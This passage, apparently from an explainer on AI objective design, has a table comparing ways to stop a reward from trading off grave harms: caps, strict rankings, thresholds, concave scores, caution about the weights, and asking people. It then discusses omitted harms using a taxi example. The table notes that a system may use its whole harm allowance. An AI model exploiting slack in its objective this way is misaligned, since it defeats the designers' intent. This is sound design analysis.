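|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on grave harm | Remain | Can't push grave harm above the cap, but too strict a cap favours inaction | Created, since the system may use the whole allowance |
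| Strict ranking | Remain | Can't outweigh grave harm, but any risk favours inaction | Avoided, unless the designer allows slack |
| Threshold for each harm | Remain | Add up only above the threshold | Created |
| Concave scores | Remain | Still add up across people, at a different rate | Avoided if the curve is smooth |
| Caution about the weights | Reduced if the system considers the right possibilities | Less likely to outweigh grave harm, but uncertainty favours inaction | Avoided |
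| Questions to people | Reduced if the harm is among the features the system can ask about | Better weights, but the harms still add up | Avoided |

Only the last two methods address omitted harms, because a designer can't cap, rank or transform a harm that she hasn't thought of. Even a robot that asks questions starts from a list of features that a person or program drew up. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a language model removes features that seem irrelevant before the robot looks for gaps, so the robot never asks about a harm that the language model wrongly dismissed.

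A designer can combine these methods. The taxi company could cap injuries, give jolts a smoothly rising penalty within that cap, and ask passengers what the penalty leaves out. It would have to choose a cap as well as a weight, and keep asking passengers as conditions changed, just as the designers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe have to keep replacing their proxy. But if the company estimated the risk of injury correctly, a mistake in the weight of a jolt would make rides slower or less comfortable without raising expected injuries above the cap.
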